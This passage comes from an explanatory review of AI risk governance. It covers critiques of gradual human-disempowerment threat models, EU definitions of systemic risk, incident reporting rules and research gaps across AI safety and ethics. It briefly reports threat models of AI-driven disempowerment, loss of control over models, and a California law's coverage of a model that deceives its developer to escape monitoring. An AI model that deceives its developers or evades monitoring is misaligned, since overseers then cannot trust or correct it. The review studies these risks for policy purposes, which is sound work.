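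Influence over public opinion is a weaker part of the reply. The effects of a single conversation with AI mostly fade within a month, and opponents of AI could use the same tools. So the persuasion experiments don't show that companies could persuade a whole population not to resist, although companies control which positions their chatbots will argue for.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer the point about institutions by pointing to competition. If Europe protected human jobs and its economy fell behind, it might eventually have to give up the protection or lose its influence. This depends on how large the advantage of removing people is and how far a country can shield itself from rivals. Countries keep costly labor and environmental laws despite competition, but a large enough gap in wealth or military power could be harder to tolerate.

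Bales can also answer that a threat model is not a forecast, and compares it to NASA's practice of examining how a mission could fail without claiming that it will. Jedlička's paper doesn't analyze Bales's model, and much of the criticism wouldn't apply to it. The defense works less well for Kulveit and colleagues, who claim that incremental progress poses "a substantial risk" of eventual disempowerment, because a claim about the size of a risk has to account for whatever would reduce it.

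Jedlička expects that resistance could lead to violence between groups who depend on AI companies and people who have lost their work or autonomy. Unrest might slow the spread of AI and so make disempowerment less likely, but in Bales's model it also weakens the state and makes every other harm harder to manage. The critique therefore gives more reason to doubt that decline would be smooth than to doubt that it would be severe.

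Jedlička makes several further concessions. Societies have often corrected course in the past, but the evidence comes only from those that survived, and none of them faced a technology more capable than themselves. A failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. The paper also leaves open when each kind of resistance would be decisive. Events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, so observers could not tell which side was right even after many quiet years.

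## How law and company policies define systemic risk

Companies can obey a law that requires them to assess harms only if they know which harms it covers. Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread through connected systems or build up across many uses. The idea comes from finance, where one bank's collapse can bring down others. Two EU laws require technology companies to assess systemic risks, but each gives the term its own narrower meaning.

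### The two EU definitions

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and contains a list of systemic risks instead of a definition. As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination;
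- damage to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being.

The EU AI Act does define systemic risk, but only for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
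2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). This threshold is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't measure how people use the model, so a smaller model that every hospital depended on could fall below it.

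The first condition excludes the most risks. Hacker and colleagues conclude, reluctantly, that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If old and new models all had a 10% chance of causing some disaster, that risk would not be systemic in the legal sense, but one that rose from 1% to 3% with the newest models might be. A model could also lose its legal status as a model with systemic risk when better ones appeared, even if people kept using it in the same way.

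The flooded consultation falls outside both the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and older chatbots can already write a polished comment. The harm resembles the damage to civic discourse covered by the Digital Services Act, but that law applies to a chatbot only if it is part of a very large platform or search engine. Recital 110 of the AI Act is broader and mentions harm to democratic processes, but recitals only help people interpret a law and don't create duties.

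### How the code of practice turns a category into a duty

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every company signing it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

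For each of these, a provider works through roughly the following steps before releasing a model:

1. Describe scenarios in which the harm could happen.
2. Test the model and gather other evidence, such as records of past incidents.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
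5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If it isn't, add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess it again.
6. Report the assessment to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The methods can be persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. El-Sayed and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish manipulation from persuasion by good reasons. Under the code's definition, a propaganda chatbot that overwhelmed voters with mostly accurate facts could count as manipulative. Sycophancy fits the definition poorly, because flattering every user is neither strategic nor targeted.

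Providers must also consider other risks, and the code's examples include harm to democratic processes and concentration of power. But they can drop any risk that doesn't meet the AI Act's three conditions. For the remaining risks, they can use other criteria if measurable tiers aren't suitable. A provider could consider flooded consultations, conclude that older models cause the same problem, and drop the risk.

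The code also covers interactions between harms. Providers have to judge whether one risk could trigger others, and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable as well as each risk separately. They choose the method themselves, so one company might add up its estimates for each risk while another looks for ways the harms could amplify one another.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The table combines the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) with the list of banned practices on the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

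| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

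According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarizes an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to check those claims.

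Sources disagree about how much legal protection a company gets from signing the code. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories benefit from a presumption that they comply with the law. European Parliament Research says only official technical standards can provide that presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, is voluntary and states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing probably still makes compliance easier to demonstrate.

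### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's definition is too narrow and base their own framework on research in finance, nuclear safety and complex systems. They identify systemic risk by four features: large scale, collective harm that can exceed the sum of individual harms, damage that may be irreversible, and connections through which failures spread unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which these risks can arise.

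| Level | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model or platform | A biased model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation together |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Trading systems react alike and make a market panic worse |
| Model and platform | A platform amplifies what a model produces | Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X |
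| Model and institution | A public body or financial institution builds AI into important decisions | Predictive policing carries old biases into decisions about where to send officers |

The levels are useful because they point to different remedies. Ten agencies that share one model could switch some of their work to another supplier. That would help much less if all the suppliers had trained their models on similar data.

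At the third level, there is a gap between the two laws. When a very large platform uses a general-purpose model, the AI Act generally presumes that the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is enough, unless significant new risks appear. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if the assessment examines the model and the platform together. Separate tests might find a few biased answers in the model and none in the recommendation algorithm, but miss that the algorithm could show those answers to millions of people.

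The flooded consultation fits poorly even in this broader framework. It involves several models, but none of them fails. It also involves an institution, but members of the public, not the agency, are using the AI. The four features describe the problem better than the four levels do because the loss is collective.

### Discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues test both laws and their own framework on three kinds of harm.

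| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Explicitly covered | Covered, in their view | Systemic |
| Hallucinations, or false and misleading output | Covered if a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful | Systemic when they pollute shared information |
| Environmental damage | Arguably covered, through its effects on health and rights | Covered, in their view | Systemic |

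Discrimination meets the AI Act's market condition fairly easily, because biased hiring keeps people out of jobs that suit them and biased lending restricts access to capital. The condition about advanced models is harder to meet, because research on whether larger models are more biased has produced mixed results. Hacker and colleagues therefore rely partly on the argument that more people use and trust the most advanced models, so any remaining bias has a wider effect.

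Hallucinations are difficult for the opposite reason, since they tend to become less common as models improve. In one comparison that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. The newer model could still pose a greater risk if its mistakes were more convincing. For example, if readers believed half of the older model's errors and 80% of the newer one's (both invented figures), they would accept 20 false answers in every 100 from the older model and about 23 from the newer one. Hacker and colleagues consider this at best a narrow basis for bringing hallucinations under the AI Act.

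The decisions to include discrimination and exclude hallucinations are hard to reconcile. If wider use makes bias specific to advanced models, it should do the same for hallucinations, which also reach more people through a popular model. Either hallucinations should be included too, or wider use is a weak reason to include discrimination.

Environmental damage fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk better than the Digital Services Act's, because larger models typically need more computing power, and therefore more energy and water. The Digital Services Act doesn't list the environment separately, so including it requires arguing that health and other rights depend on a habitable planet.

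Their own framework classifies all three harms as systemic, so the test shows that the framework is broad but gives little indication of what it excludes. It does exclude isolated errors. For example, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, which was serious for him but would not be systemic if such cases remained exceptional. The framework has no numerical threshold for when they would stop being exceptional.

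### What counts as a reportable incident

The definition of systemic risk determines what companies look for in advance, and the definition of an incident determines what they report afterward. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, with those in the AI Act and two US state laws. The last column applies each definition to a consultation from which officials gradually learn less.

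| Source | What counts | The slow loss of a consultation's value |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | An "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Possibly, as harm to a community |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Probably not, unless it breaches such a law |
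| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California, after amendment | No |

The OECD's definition includes the word "circumstance", so it doesn't require anything to happen on a particular day. But the definition is a benchmark for governments and others to adopt, so it doesn't oblige any company to report.

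California's law is narrower than the AI Act on most kinds of damage, but broader in that a developer may have to report a model that deceived the developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. The AI Act's definition mainly covers harm that has already occurred. An earlier version of New York's law set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it would also not have covered a poorly informed agency.

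A slow harm that meets a definition may still never be reported. Suppose that reliance on AI caused doctors to find growths in 24% of patients instead of 28%. Among 10,000 patients, they would miss growths in 400 more people, some of whom might become seriously ill. That could meet both the OECD's and the AI Act's definitions, but nobody could tell which patients the software had affected. Under the code of practice, a provider has up to 15 days to report serious harm to health, but that period starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may never happen.

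The AI Act has two reporting duties. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes the duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission has published a template for these reports. The other duty applies to high-risk systems, and may have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) extends this second duty beyond serious incidents to "widespread infringements". That could help with harm spread thinly over many people, but only if someone has broken the law.

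### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

AI companies also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company says it added the threshold because people need to know its AI can't be misused in this way as it becomes part of everyday life.

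In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It chose to address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. Under that version of the framework, OpenAI tracked only severe risks that were, among other things, measurable and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A company that signs the EU code must still set measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation, even if its own framework leaves persuasion out.

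Both approaches leave out much of the influence that researchers have studied. Google DeepMind's threshold covers only misuse in direct conversations, so it excludes sycophantic models that nobody is misusing and AI-written propaganda that people read elsewhere. OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude harms that build up gradually, unless they are irreversible.

Choosing a threshold for manipulation is also difficult. AI would already have passed a threshold of "more persuasive than expert humans" in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but most of that effect faded within months. Effects varied by subject and country in Google DeepMind's own study, so a model could be above a threshold in one setting and below it in another. A company can also measure a shift in opinion quite precisely and still not know how large a shift would cause severe harm.

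### The case for narrow and broad definitions

The arguments for a narrow definition are largely practical. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only five to 15 providers. In their statement accompanying the European Commission text, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed the computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold and make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models.

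The EU's limited staffing strengthens their case. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is between two and seven people per provider if there are five to 15 providers, but only about one for every eight models if there were 300. With narrow categories, companies also know in advance what to test. Hacker and colleagues cite critics of the Digital Services Act's open-ended list, who fear that political pressure and negotiation with platforms will decide what it covers.

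The main argument for a broad definition is that measurable risks aren't necessarily the most harmful ones. For example, less advanced image models already produce fake nude pictures of real people. Hacker and colleagues also point out that research on systemic risk in finance concentrates on how institutions affect one another, and that an assessment of one advanced model can easily miss interactions of this kind.

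One proposal is to separate two questions that the AI Act combines: which risks are systemic, and which companies have to assess them. Lawmakers could define systemic risk broadly and still exempt small companies or models below a certain threshold. This would answer much of the objection about staffing, but each assessment would take longer and the additional risks would be no easier to measure.

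Reach might be easier to measure. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the EU, proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model. This measure would cover bias in a popular model even if it wasn't among the most advanced. But it would leave out people affected only indirectly, such as an official who has never used a chatbot but reads a thousand AI-written comments.

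A load test like the one Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose could measure the harm to a consultation. For example, staff might find nine out of ten important comments before a flood of AI-written ones, but only four out of ten during it. The result would depend on the agency's procedures and every chatbot the public had used, so it wouldn't show which company should have prevented the harm.

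## What fragmented research misses

A load test of a public consultation needs people from different fields who know how chatbots write, how agencies read submissions and how to run an experiment, and these people may never work together. Researchers have looked for gaps like this by counting the risks that frameworks list, the papers that people co-author, the tests that developers publish and the subjects that governments address. A low count can result from neglect or from the counting method.

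### Entries in a catalogue

The 65 frameworks in the MIT review by Slattery and colleagues cover an average of eight of its 24 subdomains. The broadest, published by Gabriel and colleagues in 2024, covers 19. The review reports this as 70%, but 19 of 24 is 79%.

A framework can have good reason to cover only a third of the subdomains. One for privacy lawyers should leave most of them out, and three frameworks that each covered a different eight would together cover all 24. But a framework that includes only one of two harms can't describe a link between them. Over-reliance appears in 32% of the frameworks and pollution of the information ecosystem in 16%. If authors chose these topics independently, about 5% of the frameworks, or three of the 65, would include both. Even those three might not describe how relying on AI summaries without ever opening their sources could weaken the news.

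The share of catalogued risks is harder to interpret. Pollution of the information ecosystem makes up 1% of the 1,612 risks and over-reliance 4%, compared with 8% for toxic content. These shares depend on how finely authors divide a subject, which the rounded percentages make it possible to estimate:

| Subdomain | Entries (approximate) | Frameworks (approximate) | Entries per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
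| Competitive dynamics | 16 | 14 | 1 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 64 | 21 | 3 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 129 | 21 | 6 |
| Multi-agent risks | 48 | 3 | 15 |

Toxic content and over-reliance appear in about the same number of frameworks, but toxic content has twice as many entries, perhaps because authors list hate speech, violence and pornography separately. One long report can make a subject look well covered. Only about three frameworks mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, but these risks have about three times as many entries as competitive dynamics.

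The catalogue also counts only classifications, so even a very large experiment on persuasion would add nothing to it unless the researchers proposed a scheme for classifying risks.

### Severity, concern and neglect

Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, makes up about 1% of the catalogue. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Its small share of the catalogue despite this rating suggests neglect, but a race is mainly a cause of other harms, and an author may need only one entry to describe it.

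A risk is neglected if it gets less attention than its severity and the prospects of reducing it justify. The Delphi study measured perceived severity, but not which remedies would work. Experts also gave estimates for a scenario in which organizations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, while the chance from environmental harm was still 12%. Competitive dynamics may be easier to restrain, or risks with high initial estimates may have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

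Over-reliance ranked 20th for severity but eighth when experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. The two rankings reflect different groups of people, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but all of them chose their top concerns from the full list. The severity scale may also have contributed to the difference, because it suits sudden damage better than gradual change. Pollution of the information ecosystem, which the study shortened to "loss of consensus reality", was among the top three concerns of 21.6% of experts, the same share as dangerous capabilities.

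Separate ratings also can't show how likely the risks are to occur together. Suppose each of the 18 risks above the study's 10% mark had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but if they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined probability, but they think the outcomes are probably correlated. A government planning for emergencies would need to know how correlated they are, because one very large disaster and several separate ones call for different preparations.

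### What governments write about

Government documents focus on a different set of risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, proposals, standards and similar documents, mostly from the United States, by the risks they cover. It found that security vulnerabilities, governance failure and lack of robustness appeared in the most documents. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm appeared in the fewest.

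*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 and compares them with the Delphi ratings. The table combines its counts with the catalogue's.

| Subdomain | Share of catalogued risks | Share of 65 frameworks | Share of 684 federal documents | Delphi experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
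| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 37% | Tied for highest severity |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | 18% | Tied for highest severity |
| False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | 13% | Fifth in severity |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% | 12% | 20th in severity, eighth in concern |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 1% | 16% | 6% | A top-three concern for 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics is near the bottom of the catalogue but is the fourth most frequently mentioned risk in the federal documents, so whether it seems neglected depends on which source is used. Most of the mentions are brief, and only 41 of the 251 documents that raise the risk describe detailed measures against it. The count may also be too high, because the language model sometimes detected coverage that wasn't there. It might count a bill that urges the country to win an AI race as one that warns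 about the race.

Pollution of the information ecosystem has low counts in every column except the last. These low counts are better evidence of a gap, but not proof, because the archive that supplied the documents leaves out most general laws, even those that also apply to AI. For instance, the Delphi experts judged finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, but only 20% of the federal documents on that risk mention finance. That share may be low because banks already have to follow many rules that never mention AI.

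The devaluation of human effort, perhaps the nearest MIT category to the flooded consultation, appears in 16 of the documents, none of which covers it in detail. But agencies handle public comments under general administrative law, which the archive would also tend to omit. Hung and colleagues therefore treat low coverage as a reason to investigate further. They also count a bill that never passed the same as a major executive order.

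### Two communities of researchers

Links between harms are easier to miss if the people who study them don't work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined this problem in AI safety and AI ethics research. They describe safety research as focused on controlling advanced systems and preventing catastrophe, and ethics research as focused on bias, accountability and other present harms.

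Some ethics researchers argue that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people AI is already harming. From an engineering viewpoint, though, calls for justice can be too general to guide changes to a model.

Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

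It seems unlikely that 83% of all collaborations join two people who both work only on safety or both work only on ethics, given the study's own table of authors. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% had a mix of safety and ethics work, 27% had only safety work and 22% had only ethics work.

Two other percentages in the paper suggest an explanation. In collaborations involving a safety author, the partner was also a safety author 73.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every link between the communities, there were therefore 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of links within a community is then

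(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, which leaves no room for a third category of author. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either excluded mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. If they excluded them, the 83.1% describes less than half of the authors. If they assigned them to sides, two people who have each published on both subjects could count as an example of insularity.

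Some division remains on either reading. If only the pure authors counted and they chose collaborators at random, about 51% of their collaborations would be within one community, well below 83%. The 51% of authors with mixed work also overstates how many people bridge the two communities, because a single keyword from the other list makes a paper mixed. If 9.5% of one community's papers were mixed in this way, the same share as in the whole dataset, an author who wrote five papers, all within that community, would have a 39% chance of counting as mixed.

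Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the safety and ethics communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network. Their data on distance are more persuasive, since only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

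Co-authorship is weak evidence of whether people read each other's work. The 12 conferences cover machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, but none specializes in human-computer interaction or economics. The co-authorship network therefore can't show whether people who study over-reliance know about research on the market for news.

One of the paper's proposals is a shared benchmark that would measure both how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and how fairly it treats different groups. Developers could then see whether improving one made the other worse, which separate benchmarks can miss.

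### Tests of models, people and institutions

Developers and independent researchers also decide which harms to test for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored each source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. Scores ranged from 0, if the source reported no evaluation, to 3, if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result.

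Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team selected and scored them. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, but the team found independent studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so few of those could score zero.

Developers have reported much less about their environmental impact since late 2023, even though earlier reports show that they can. One developer told researchers that "the environment has become a touchy subject". Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned moderators' working conditions. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps, because only the company knows how much computing power it used or how it treated its moderators.

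The seven subjects don't include persuasion or over-reliance. Reuel and colleagues limited the review to properties that developers can often assess before anyone uses a model for a particular purpose. They deliberately excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or the concentration of authority. This limit is reasonable, but it means the review can't show how often anyone tests for persuasion or reliance. It wasn't designed to count evaluations such as Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation.

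In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues described three layers at which harm can originate, which help to locate this gap. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, summarize them as capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The flooded consultation raises a different question at each layer:

| Layer | Question about the consultation | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
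| Capability | Can the chatbot write an accurate, polite comment? | Give it test prompts and score the answers |
| Human interaction | Does the comment still express what the person thinks? | Compare people's views and comments with and without AI help |
| Systemic impact | Do officials still learn what they need to know? | Send a mock agency more and more comments |

A chatbot could pass the first test and fail the other two. Most of the subjects Reuel and colleagues cover belong to the capability layer, although environmental impacts and working conditions don't fit it well. The gap in their review is at the second and third layers, which include experiments on persuasion and over-reliance and research on feedback loops.

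Skipping the second layer has misled researchers before. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) gives the example of explainable AI. Developers assumed that explanations would improve people's decisions and did not foresee the over-reliance that later experiments found.

To find out why studies of people are scarce, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. They broadly agreed that such studies are valuable, but often lacked the time, money and access to participants to do them. Technical researchers tended to value these studies less and worked less often with other disciplines. Most of the researchers who took part were in North America or Europe, and many of the interviewees had already done research with people, so skepticism about its value may be more common than it was in the interviews.

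### Harms that leave no report

Developers, researchers and incident databases also emphasize different harms. Rao and colleagues examined about 461,000 model cards, documents that describe AI models, on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had never filled in the template. From the remaining sections, the team extracted 2,863 distinct risks and compared them with the MIT catalogue and 869 recorded incidents.

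Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias. Researchers focused more on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for less than 15% of incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both groups gave them relatively little attention.

The figure for malicious use and misinformation is good evidence of a gap because victims of fraud complain. The AI Incident Database, which supplied the incidents, rarely captures gradual harms such as a consultation's loss of value, so the 15% figure doesn't show that researchers worry too much about society. Funders who set priorities by incident counts would give the least money to the harms that the database is worst at recording.

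Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects and must rely on reports from the people affected. Those people can report a harm only if they know it has happened. Even when they do, there is no agreed way to count it. If a chatbot gives the same wrong tax advice to 10,000 people, a database could record one incident or 10,000. The trend in recorded incidents would then depend more on this choice than on any change in AI.

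Social media is another source of reports. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts, excluding comments, from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 575,000 about AI harms. The model then grouped the harms into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing taxonomy.

The new taxonomy fully covers 13 of the 24 MIT subdomains and partly covers eight. The three it misses include the centralization of power and AI welfare, which are abstract or concern society as a whole. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but too few to form a category. The posts also revealed harms that the MIT taxonomy doesn't name, such as unfair pay algorithms for delivery workers, grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, and extra work caused by adopting AI too early.

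The Reddit taxonomy lists over-reliance alongside addiction and dependency under psychological distress. People who feel unable to stop using a chatbot may post about it, but those who have accepted a false answer usually don't know it was false. Reddit posts can therefore reveal dependence sooner than a literature review, but can miss over-reliance in the stricter sense of accepting wrong advice.

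The data are also noisy. Of 50 posts checked after the model had identified them as describing AI harm, 70% did. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would be mistakes, though a later stage may remove some of them. General frustration was the most common category, assigned to 45% of posts. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues present the posts as early warnings to investigate by other methods, a use that suits this evidence better than estimating how common each harm is.

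### The case for several taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues argue against resolving these differences with a single taxonomy that everyone uses. Taxonomies can differ because people use them to answer different questions. An engineer wants to know what failed, a court who was responsible, and a health agency how many people were hurt. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Legal definitions, however, have to agree because they determine what a company must do, and conflicting definitions create a problem for a company that operates under both.

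The Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues supports this argument. They kept their own categories and then compared them one by one with MIT's 24 subdomains. Requiring them to use the MIT subdomains instead would have made their results easier to compare with other studies, but it would have hidden the grief over AI companions inside a broader category. Comparing categories afterward preserves the detail and still lets other researchers combine findings.

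Several taxonomies can still miss the same problem. For example, errors that fade in people alone or in AI alone can grow when people and AI influence each other. Classifying human errors under one scheme and AI errors under another would not reveal this growth. Adding a third scheme wouldn't help unless it recorded how human and AI errors affect each other.

Incident databases could begin to link harms by adding a field for earlier harms that contributed to the reported one. An editor could then note, for example, that a council started using AI summaries because AI-written letters had overwhelmed its staff. Coders would probably disagree more about these links than about categories, since they would have to judge what would have happened without the earlier harm.
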